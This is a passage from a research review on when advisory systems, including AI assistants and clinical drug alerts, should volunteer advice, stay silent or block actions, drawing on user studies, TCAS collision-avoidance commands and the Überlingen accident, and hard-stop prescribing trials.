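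Opening an offer is also a weak sign that it helped. Only 27% of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The researchers did not collect any code, to protect the developers' privacy, so they could not measure whether it improved. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to act on a suggestion the assistant volunteered, compared with 101 seconds for one they requested. But more of the volunteered suggestions were ready to apply with a click, which may explain much of the difference.

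*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) separated timing from presentation by giving each of 18 computer science students three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also offered help when the student seemed stuck or reached a likely boundary, such as finishing a block of code or running the program. The third used the same timing rules but also showed the AI as a moving cursor, labelled with what it was doing, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

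Students understood the second version's responses faster than those of the version that waited for requests. But despite its good timing, the second version disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. The third version significantly reduced the disruption. Because the second and third versions used the same timing rules, the improvement must have come from how the help appeared.

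A pause in the work can be hard to recognize. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), the assistant offered help after 30 seconds without any typing, cursor movement or change of selection, and waited longer the next time if the student ignored it. Some of these offers felt like interruptions because the students were still thinking. A person who stops typing may be at the hardest point of the task, when they have the most to hold in mind. Finishing a block of code is a better sign of a breakpoint than inactivity.

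### When the alert is about the decision

In the experiments with news stories and shape puzzles, an interruption could only disrupt the main task. An alert about the order on a doctor's screen may require a much smaller shift of attention, and it can even serve as a reminder. For example, "Check kidney function before dosing" would bring back a goal that another interruption might have made the doctor forget.

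Kotalwar and colleagues found some evidence that people tolerate this kind of interruption. They randomly assigned 117 adults to one of three versions of an AI tutor for calculus. One version watched their handwritten work through a phone camera and spoke up without being asked, for example to point out an error. People who received these messages rated them as supportive rather than intrusive, and about a third wanted them more often. Their scores on a later test without help did not differ detectably from those of the other groups.

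Relevance can also make an interruption worse. Some experiments that McFarlane reviews found that people had more trouble recovering when the interrupting task resembled the main one, though some of this evidence was weak. One explanation is that similar material interferes in memory. A doctor comparing two antibiotics could confuse their doses after reading an alert about a third. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* suggests that people interrupted in the middle of a decision may remember only part of the information they had seen and carry on from there. The doctor might then choose an antibiotic without recalling an allergy mentioned five minutes before.

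Interruptions may also do more harm in demanding work than in simple office tasks. McFarlane cites a study in which interruptions improved performance on some simple tasks but worsened it on complex ones. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance (2017)* found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes affected reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring a changing situation. Monitoring is closer to the work of an anesthetist or control-room operator, though these were experimental tasks. People in such jobs may also get few pauses when things go wrong, which is when an advisor would have the most to warn them about.

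The greatest difficulty with waiting is that advice about a decision can come too late to be useful. A news story is just as useful after the student finishes a correction, and a developer can usually still change code after a commit. But in prescribing, the natural pause comes when the prescriber signs the order, and a warning may be too late by then. The bounded deferral that Horvitz and colleagues tested on office messages limits the wait, but for some orders the limit would have to be a few seconds.

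An advisor could instead use a smaller breakpoint inside the decision, such as the moment after the doctor picks a drug and before they set the dose. The alert would arrive while the choice was still open and before the doctor had made a detailed plan. The health system that moved its HIV screening reminder to the point where clinicians order laboratory tests did something similar. Clinicians were still working at that point, but they were already thinking about tests. The best moment for advice may be when the person is making the relevant choice, even if they would be less busy a minute later.

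Sometimes an advisor cannot wait for a pause to give a warning. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew that was preparing to take off from Detroit when an air traffic controller interrupted their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew needed this information before takeoff. But they never went back to the checklist, and they took off without setting the wing flaps properly. When the plane got into trouble, they mistook the problem for wind shear and crashed. Waiting until they had finished the checklist might have prevented this, but so might a cue to return to it. An AI advisor that has to interrupt a doctor halfway through an order could afterwards bring them back to the order and highlight the next unfinished step.

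## Advising only on request or only when needed

Waiting for a pause makes an alert less disruptive, but a doctor who did not need the alert still has to deal with it. Advocates of restraint want fewer alerts. The stricter ones would have the advisor only answer questions. Others would let it volunteer advice, but only when the person would probably do worse without it.

### Leaving the user in control

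In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether software should take the initiative at all. Maes built agents, programs that learn a person's interests and make suggestions unasked, such as a film the person might like. She argued that people have too much to keep track of and must delegate some of it. Shneiderman preferred direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at things on the screen, see the result at once and can undo it.

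Shneiderman's main concern was that people take responsibility for their decisions. He argued that they can do so if they feel in control, which requires a display they understand and a system they can predict. The way he recommended presenting information comes close to advice on request. The system shows an overview, the user zooms in and filters, and the system then supplies "details-on-demand." But he did not say that software should give advice only when asked, and he favored automation that made users more productive.

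An audience member said that users make many mistakes and asked how the two positions applied to medicine and cockpits. Maes replied that she had worked on problems where errors, such as recommending the wrong web page, did little harm. Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed. If they are unsure how an automatic system will behave, they are likely to switch it off, even when it could have helped. This is a reason to give an advisor simple, fixed rules about when it speaks.

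Some evidence suggests that people dislike help they did not ask for. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 American workers imagined preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague, then rated how much the help threatened their view of themselves, for example by making them question their competence. The average rating for ChatGPT's help was 2.70 when the worker had not asked for it and 2.37 when the worker had.

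In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an assistant that offered help and waited for permission felt about as threatening as one that produced a draft unasked. Asking first, as LookOut did when it was unsure, may not make unrequested help less threatening. But the differences were small, and participants only read about a situation. They might also feel differently about a warning that a patient could bleed.

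### Errors the person has not noticed

The main difficulty with advice on request is that people do not ask about errors they have not noticed. For example, a doctor who has overlooked that a patient takes warfarin has no reason to ask which antibiotic is safest, but needs that advice more than a doctor who knows about the warfarin and might ask.

Shneiderman's solution was to display the things people might miss. One of his demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on their treatment. Viewers could see at once that many cases had passed the 25-day limit. They also noticed some odd lines of dots, which turned out to be young people arrested together in drug busts. Another display showed a young person's whole history on one screen, including any mention of suicide risk.

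A prescribing screen could likewise keep showing the patient's warfarin beside the new order. The doctor would not have to think to ask about it, but might still overlook it, as clinicians overlook other warnings that do not interrupt them.

People also fail to ask even when they know help is available. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, describes a trial in which 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Some had an AI mentor that answered only when asked. For the others, the mentor also started conversations at natural boundaries, such as the beginning of a new chapter, unless the learner had used it recently.

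Among learners whose mentor waited, 31.8% never used it, compared with 8.1% of those whose mentor spoke first. Learners whose mentor waited exchanged an average of 2.9 messages with it, compared with 10.5 in the other group, and felt more in control. Both groups improved on a test after the video, with no significant difference between them, though a trial this small could miss a modest benefit. An earlier version of the AI advisor in the Kenyan clinics also worked on request.

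### When the person knows they are stuck

Help on request should work best when people can tell that they need it. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with 66 people, who solved puzzles by sliding cars around a board to clear a path for a red one. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget, which fell by one cent per second and by five cents for every move the AI made. Participants received a bonus equal to the average amount they had left.

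A third of the participants had no AI. Another third could press a button and choose how many moves the AI should make. For the rest, the AI stepped in once they had been inactive for a length of time they had set before the puzzle began.

The AI always followed the shortest solution, but people who had it got no further on average than people who worked alone. Those with the timer finished with less money than those without AI. People with the button and people with the timer made similar progress and spent similar amounts, so letting people choose when to get help made their results neither better nor worse. People with the timer rated the AI as more helpful, but the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got.

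Preferences also depended on how people worked. Among participants without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves said they would want help on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help triggered by failed attempts. A person who is stuck on a puzzle knows it, but a prescriber may see nothing wrong with a dangerous prescription.

People don't necessarily use advice sparingly when they have to ask for it, either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

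In one experiment, people who could consult the AI did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. They declined to answer 2% of the time and got 11% of the questions right, while people without AI declined 32% of the time and got 28% right. When participants won ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got 16% right, still below the 27% for people without AI.

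When the advice appeared automatically in a further experiment, people declined to answer 1% of the time. An ordinary assistant would be right more often, so the loss of accuracy here is larger than it would be with one. But having to request the advice did little to keep people from relying on it.

### Learning when advice will help

If people often cannot tell when they need advice, a system might learn to predict when they do. Under selective advising, also called abstention, the system advises only when its advice is expected to improve the person's decision. Whether advice helps depends on the person as well as the system, so an advisor that is right 90% of the time may do harm on cases that the person gets right 95% of the time.

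Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a selective advisor for decisions about releasing defendants before trial. Judges in the United States estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, often with the help of a risk score from an algorithm. In Noti and Chen's system, the person makes an estimate first. A second program, the advising policy, then uses the case, that estimate and the algorithm's score to decide whether to show the score. The person can revise the estimate only if they see the score.

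Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, in which 250 people had assessed defendants whose later behavior was on record. They labeled an estimate "advise" if the algorithm's score had been closer to the truth than the person's, and "do not advise" otherwise. About a third were labeled "advise". The policy learned to predict the label for new cases.

They tested it on 1,096 people recruited online, who each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. The table shows how often each policy made the right choice about showing the score. It also gives the accuracy of people's final estimates, measured as one minus the squared error, and the share of defendants who broke their release terms but whom people had rated low risk.

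| When people saw the algorithm's score | Right choice about advising | Accuracy of final estimates | Risky defendants rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 36.3% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 43.6% |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 41.8% |
| When the learned policy chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 51.4% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 100% | 0.825 | 37.5% |

People made more accurate estimates with the learned policy than with constant advice, although they saw the score in only 37% of cases. They made less accurate estimates with random advice than with constant advice, so the improvement came from choosing the right cases. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because the researchers used the actual outcomes to decide when to show the score.

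But people with the learned policy also missed more of the risky defendants than people with constant advice. They wrongly rated fewer safe defendants as high risk (23%, compared with 38%), but that trade-off could be a bad one in prescribing, where a missed error can do far more harm than a needless check. A hospital would need to train the policy to give more weight to missed errors, as the cost-benefit threshold does.

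Selective advice also seemed to help people learn. With the learned policy, people's first estimates were at least as good as the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 58% for people who always saw the score and 52% for people who never did. This share rose over the session, and the policy gave less advice as it rose. But people's first estimates improved only slightly when measured against what the defendants actually did, so much of what people learned may have been how to match the algorithm's estimates.

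Constant advice made people imitate the algorithm more. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who always saw its score almost never did either. People without advice gave zero in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. People advised under the learned policy kept this strength, giving zero in 11% of cases.

### Choosing by the effect on the person

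Noti and Chen's labels record whether the algorithm was closer to the truth, but not whether people would make good use of its score. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, base the choice on people's decisions instead. For a case x, let r₀(x) be the chance that a typical person decides wrongly without the advice, and r₁(x) the chance that they decide wrongly with it. The value of the advice is

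V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

If the advisor can advise on only a limited share of cases, it should choose those where advice has the highest value, and never one where the value is negative. Suppose doctors get 10% of one kind of order wrong without advice and 4% wrong with it. The value of advice is the drop in the error rate, or 0.06. On another kind of order, they get 2% wrong without advice and 3% wrong with it, because it occasionally misleads them. The value is −0.01, so the advisor should not advise on these orders even if it is still under its limit.

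Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore use data in which different people judged the same case under each condition. A hospital could collect such data safely by giving past cases to two groups of doctors, only one of which receives advice. The resulting policy for when to advise would suit the average doctor but could be wrong for one who is unusually good or bad at a particular kind of order.

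The researchers also compared their policy with letting people choose when to see the advice. In two user studies, people did better with the policy or about equally well, depending on the task. The results may be mixed because people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had requested it. A system may therefore be better than people at picking the right cases, but lose some of that advantage because they did not ask for the advice.

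### Keeping people willing to listen

These methods judge each case separately, but the model in *When not to help* also counts the effect of advice on later decisions. Steyvers and Mayer give their simulated person a level of engagement, θ, which is the chance that the person follows the next piece of advice. It changes according to two rules:

- after redundant advice, θ becomes θ(1 − η)
- after advice that prevents a mistake, θ becomes θ + (1 − θ)η

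The number η sets how fast engagement changes, and its default value is 0.3. Once redundant advice has reduced θ to 0.17, as in the earlier example, one useful piece of advice raises it to 0.42 and a second raises it to 0.59. It also rises when the person makes a mistake, whether they ignored advice or received none.

The system cannot observe engagement (θ) directly, so it estimates it from how familiar each decision is and whether the person got it right. It then simulates the next several decisions and advises only if doing so leads to more correct decisions overall. With the default settings, simulated people were right 86.6% of the time with the best timing, 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with none. When engagement changed more slowly (η = 0.1), the gap between the best timing and constant advice grew from three percentage points to six.

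Most of the improvement over working alone therefore came from simply having an advisor, which is unsurprising because its advice was never wrong. If the advisor made mistakes, keeping people engaged would also make them more likely to follow bad advice. The model also assumes that the system gets immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct, but a hospital may not know for days whether an order caused a bleed.

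Nobody appears to have tested Steyvers and Mayer's engagement rule directly on people. Noti and Chen's experiment offers some indirect support. Among people who saw the algorithm's score at random times, those who saw it less often adopted it more often (correlation −0.23). The relationship was weak, and the experiment could not show why it arose.

### People who feel expert and people who do not

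*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to an advisor that sometimes stays silent. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. Two of the options were good, and the AI always recommended one of those.

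One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise when it judged that its advice would help. In fact, it withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and showed "No advice available" instead. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

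| Share who accepted the advice | Advice on every decision | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between people who felt expert and people who did not. The fall among those who did not feel expert was not significant on its own. The AI withheld advice at random and all its advice was sound, so better advice cannot explain the rise among those who felt expert.

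The advisor's silences seem to have kept people who felt expert from becoming less willing to accept advice. When their first answer was poor, those who always received advice accepted 57% of it early in the session and 41% later. Among those whose advisor was sometimes silent, acceptance went from 61% to 67%. The decline resembles the falling engagement in Steyvers and Mayer's model, but these figures rest on only 182 answers and the decline could be chance. The model also does not explain why other people did not benefit from the silences.

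Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who are confident in their own judgment, because they have to keep weighing the two against each other. People who felt they were experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes stayed silent than when it always gave advice (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But in the researchers' analysis, the lower burden accounted for only about two percentage points of the rise in acceptance.

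Accepting more advice is useful only if it leads to better decisions. An exploratory analysis found that withholding advice had a more favorable effect on final accuracy for people who felt expert than for others. How expert people felt predicted their response, but their actual accuracy on the tasks did not. A hospital that gave less advice to doctors who felt expert would therefore also give less to overconfident doctors.

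The participants were members of the public in a 15-minute session. Evidence on alert fatigue in hospitals is a better guide to how doctors respond, because doctors get far more alerts over far longer periods.

### When silence looks like approval

An objection to selective advising is that people may take the advisor's silence as approval. If an advisor speaks only on request, its silence means that nobody has asked. But if doctors expect an advisor to warn them when they need help, they may assume that an order without a warning is safe.

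In the earlier prescribing example, only 20 of the 9,330 silent cases contained a serious error. Suppose the advisor withholds 60 of its 180 correct alerts because doctors usually catch those errors on their own. The silent cases then contain 80 serious errors, and the chance of an error in each is about four times as high. If doctors take silence as approval and check less carefully, the extra 60 errors may go uncaught. The advisor's estimate of how well doctors do alone would be out of date, because it came from doctors who were checking more carefully.

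The studies of selective advising do not show how often people would let an error through because the AI had said nothing about it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people had already given their estimate and could not change it if no advice came. Steyvers and Mayer assume that people without advice do equally well whether or not they expected some. Wolczynski and colleagues found that when the AI had stayed silent on earlier decisions, people's confidence in their first answers on later ones did not change, but they did not test whether silence led people to let errors through.

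People can adjust when an advisor's silence is unreliable, as those with the miss-prone alarm did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. But that alarm missed most failures, so its users had many chances to learn. A doctor who sees thousands of orders that draw no warning, with errors in fewer than one in a hundred, may never find out that the silence was misleading.

Asking for the person's answer first, as Noti and Chen did, keeps the system's silence from influencing that answer. In prescribing, the draft order could serve as the first answer, but doctors who expect a check may write their drafts less carefully. The system could also explain its silence, since Wolczynski and colleagues warn that people may otherwise mistake it for a system failure. A screen could distinguish "no interaction found" from "not checked," although people would trust the system more after seeing the first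 message, even when the check had missed something.

As a further safeguard, based on Shneiderman's case for predictability, a hospital could publish a short list of dangerous errors that always trigger an alert when the system detects them, even if the doctor is likely to notice them without help. The advisor could then be selective about everything else, and doctors would know which alerts it might withhold.

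## Stopping the person when the stakes are high

Even if a hospital publishes a list of errors that always trigger an alert, it still has to decide what happens when a doctor dismisses the alert. Some designers would not let the doctor decide whether to proceed, and would have the system block the order or give a command that the doctor has a duty to follow.

Forcibly stopping the person is most justified when an error is rare, fast and irreversible. People get little practice at handling rare errors, have no time to weigh advice during fast ones, and can't use advice after irreversible ones. A polite message also works only if the person notices it, and people often make serious mistakes because their attention is elsewhere. For more than 30 years, airliners have carried a system designed for such errors.

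### From warning to command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about aircraft that may hit theirs. According to a 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, uses their replies to work out where they are, and shows them as symbols on a cockpit display. Every second, it recalculates how soon each aircraft will be closest and whether the vertical gap will be safe at that point.

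If the gap will be too small, the system interrupts in two stages. The first is a traffic advisory, which above about 20,000 feet comes 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. The pilots should look for the aircraft but not maneuver based on this warning alone.

If the danger remains at 35 seconds, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory. The voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend," and a green band on an instrument shows how fast to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the command, and it announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

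The command is short because pilots should start to obey it within five seconds. Two airliners can approach each other at more than 360 meters per second, so they may still be about 13 kilometers apart when the command comes. At night, neither crew can tell by looking out the window which way to go, and neither knows what the other crew's system has advised. The BFU concluded that a crew at this point "has no better basis for a decision" than the command.

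A short command can still be unclear. An older anti-collision alert, "adjust vertical speed," meant to climb or descend more slowly. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus pilot who responded by climbing much faster, which nearly caused a collision. The current version uses "level off" instead.

TCAS relies on rules and training to get pilots to comply, because it does not take the controls. OPSGROUP, which covers flight operations, summarizes the international rule as requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless something more dangerous, such as high ground or a stall, threatens the aircraft. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the air traffic controller may not try to change the aircraft's path. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* asks airlines to make sure pilots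 have had the relevant training and understand the risks of a wrong response.

### The Überlingen collision

The rules were less clear on the night of July 1, 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard both planes. The aircraft were at the same altitude on crossing courses, and both had working TCAS. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a third aircraft from another workstation.

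| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews got a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
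| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided, both still descending |

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands. The BFU believed that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew's manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS command, but it also ranked air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. A training guide described TCAS as a "backup." The crew had studied the system in class but never practiced in a simulator equipped with it. The BFU listed incomplete and contradictory rules among the causes, along with the controller's late instruction and the staffing of the night shift.

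Quieter warnings also failed that night. The Tupolev crew had been discussing the Boeing's symbol on their display for more than a minute and a half before the first spoken alert. In Zurich, an alarm sounded 32 seconds before the collision and nobody in the control room noticed it, though the controller already knew about the conflict by then. A visual warning would have come about two minutes earlier, but maintenance work had disabled it and nothing on the controller's screen showed this. Controllers in Karlsruhe also got an alarm and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The BFU later recommended alarms that are loud enough to hear, keep sounding until the controller acknowledges them, and show when they are out of service.

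A year and a half earlier, a similar conflict had almost caused a worse accident over Japan. According to FlightGlobal, the crew of a Boeing 747 at first followed the controller instead of TCAS, and missed another airliner by a few meters. The two aircraft carried 677 people. In both cases, the crew received a TCAS command they should have followed and a conflicting one from a person they trusted.

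The BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever the controller says, and the international rule now requires this. According to Duncan Aviation, a maintenance company, engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse a command when one crew is not following it. Engineers had already developed a change of this kind before the accident, and Eurocontrol calculated that it would have separated the two aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed command.

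### How often pilots comply

Pilots still often respond incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 first resolution advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years.

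In *What's Going On Up There?*, a summary of the results, the same researchers classified only 38% of the advisories as followed. In another 58%, the pilots did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the controllers' and pilots' federations, gives the share who flew the opposite way as 34%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly.

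Some of the early failures may be due to a strict measure, since each aircraft was first checked just eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent, and one who was climbing needs longer. The radar data also updated only every four seconds. These problems are less likely to explain the failures that remained at 12 seconds.

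The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, but gaps in training may be part of the reason. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained for some of the rarer advisories, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in cases where a crew did not follow an advisory, about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

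In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested ways to improve pilots' compliance with collision-avoidance advisories. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that an advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training program was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response increased full compliance but made compliance much worse when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

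Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly. But according to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol acknowledged that cases of reduced separation were too rare and depended on too many other factors to support statistically significant conclusions.

### Newer collision-avoidance systems

Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of resolution advisories in crowded airspace and another that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the advisories. ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, should also reduce needless alerts. TCAS applies fixed rules, whereas ACAS X uses probabilities to evaluate millions of possible future states. The NBAA (2024), an American business aviation association, describes it as choosing the "least cost" option. A system can therefore use the cost-benefit view to decide whether to intervene,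 and still give a command when it does.

European rules now allow larger aircraft to carry either the airliner version of ACAS X or the latest TCAS. Both systems suppress resolution advisories near the ground, a limitation that drew attention in the United States after an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025. Either system would have given only a traffic advisory before the collision. In a simulation, a prototype for helicopters gave the helicopter's crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision.

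*Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that House and Senate lawmakers agreed in November 2026 on requirements for ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, but were still negotiating the provisions on military aviation. Seeing other aircraft's positions could alert pilots to a conflict earlier, though the Tupolev crew had also seen the other aircraft on their display.

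### A hard stop for two drugs

Prescribing software can go further than TCAS by blocking an order. Brian Strom and colleagues tested the near-hard stop for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, mentioned earlier, in a randomized trial published in 2010. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the new alert or standard practice. Penn Medicine counts 342 alerts among some 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, or about one for every 26.

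The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired effect instead of 111, so the stop changed about 85 more orders.

The review board ended the trial after six months because four patients waited up to three days for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. That is about one delay for every 21 additional orders changed. Whether the changes justified the delays depends on how many serious bleeds those changes prevented, which the results do not show. Some patients needed both drugs urgently, so the "desired" response was not always the right one.

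The earlier cost-benefit rule helps explain the problem. A hard stop makes doctors heed more correct alerts, but also more false ones. Let a₁, b₁ and c₁ be the earlier a, b and c for an ordinary alert, and a₂, b₂ and c₂ the same quantities for a hard stop. The hard stop is better than the ordinary alert when

p(a₂ − a₁)L > (c₂ − c₁) + (1 − p)(b₂ − b₁)H

This example uses the first set of figures from before (L = 1,000, H = 200, a₁ = 0.5, b₁ = 0.1 and c₁ = 10) and assumes that with a hard stop, doctors heed 95% of correct alerts and 90% of false ones, at an interruption cost of 20. An ordinary alert is worth sending when the chance of an error is above about 6%, but a hard stop is better only above 28%. Between those figures, the advisor should interrupt but let the doctor go ahead.

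If the error would do ten times as much harm, the threshold for the hard stop falls to about 4%. The threshold also falls if doctors who are right can usually get past the stop. If only 30% of them followed a false alert, the original threshold of 28% would fall to about 10%.

### Tiers of insistence

Many designers therefore match the strength of an alert to the risk. For the warfarin order, the tiers might look like this:

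| Tier | What the doctor sees | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mark | The patient's warfarin, highlighted beside the new order | Nothing |
| Passive alert | A note that the doctor can open | Nothing |
| Interruptive alert | A warning that covers the order | A click, and sometimes a reason |
| Hard stop | A blocked order | A special step, such as calling a pharmacist, if there is any way to continue |

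Alerts can also be graded more finely. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied alerts at a Japanese hospital that could be overridden with a password, which takes more effort than a click but less than a phone call. The AI advisor in the Kenyan clinics sorts its advice into red, yellow and green.

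The evidence is mixed on whether tiering alerts by risk makes doctors more likely to take advice. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. They counted advice as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. Tiering alerts by risk, requiring a reason for an override and offering shortcuts to common corrections did not appear to increase acceptance. However, they cite an earlier study in which tiering drug-interaction alerts by severity increased compliance.

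The only change that appeared to help was matching alerts to people's jobs, for example by sending some to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice that arrived in other ways. Hussain and colleagues suggest that involving pharmacists helps because they filter out irrelevant alerts and give advice more politely, and because doctors are used to consulting them about drugs.

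This comparison is weak evidence about how forceful an alert should be. Only seven of its 22 studies covered alternatives to pop-ups. Four sent alerts to pharmacists, two used fax or mail, and one let prescribers start the check themselves. None simply replaced a pop-up with a quieter mark on the same screen. The studies also took place in different hospitals and covered different drugs, so something other than the alert's design may explain the gap. Hussain and colleagues left out hard stops because they restrict what a prescriber can do.

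Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers count acceptance. Some counted only the buttons that prescribers clicked in the alert, while others also searched the patient's record for later changes. In three studies that used both methods, the second gave rates about twice as high. In one of them, the rate was 18% by the first method and 47% by the second. Searching the record catches prescribers who dismiss an alert and then lower the dose, but it also counts changes they would have made anyway.

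### When force works

Strom's randomized trial showed that force can change what people do. There is less evidence about when it also makes them safer.

Forceful alerts probably need to be rare, as resolution advisories are, because people may disable an alarm that often sounds for no reason. Hussain and colleagues mention that control tower staff had done this with a low-altitude alarm before a plane crash in 1997. But none of these studies compared rare commands with frequent ones. Rare commands also give people little practice, so a pilot who gets one advisory in nine years has to learn the response in training. Pritchett and Fleming tested training, so their results support it more directly.

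A high positive predictive value should also help. But the laboratory evidence for this, from Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues, is about alarms that people could ignore, so applying it to commands and hard stops is an inference.

TCAS itself may not meet this condition if a correct alert means one that prevents a crash. Pilots responded wrongly to hundreds of advisories in a year, but Europe did not have hundreds of collisions, so most of the advisories must have concerned aircraft that would have missed each other, even if by less than a safe distance. Pilots can reasonably obey such commands because an unnecessary one usually does little harm. The rules tell them to maneuver no more than necessary and then return promptly to their assigned path. A patient who waits three days for an urgent antibiotic faces a much greater risk.

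Giving one clear action in the command also seems to help. The evidence is pilots' mistakes with "adjust vertical speed" rather than an experiment, and pilots often respond wrongly to "climb" and "descend" too. A hard stop in prescribing is less helpful than either command, because it only tells the doctor what not to do, and the patient still has an infection. Suggesting a suitable antibiotic would give the doctor something to do next, although shortcuts of this kind did not appear to raise acceptance in Hussain and colleagues' review.

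Finally, people need a way to override the system when it is wrong. Pilots may disobey TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft, and they can do so at once. The near-hard stop in Philadelphia sometimes delayed urgent treatment too long. A faster override might have prevented those delays, but the trial could not test this because it compared the stop only with standard practice.

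## What override rates show

Clinicians usually override alerts when they are free to do so. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, November 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug interactions, such as the one between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Its pooled estimate was that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

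Such a high rate could mean that the alerts are poor and clinicians are right to dismiss them, or that clinicians are tired of alerts and now dismiss useful ones they would once have heeded. To tell these explanations apart, a hospital needs to know how many of its alerts were correct and what clinicians did with the correct ones, which the override rate doesn't show.

### Rates for different kinds of alert

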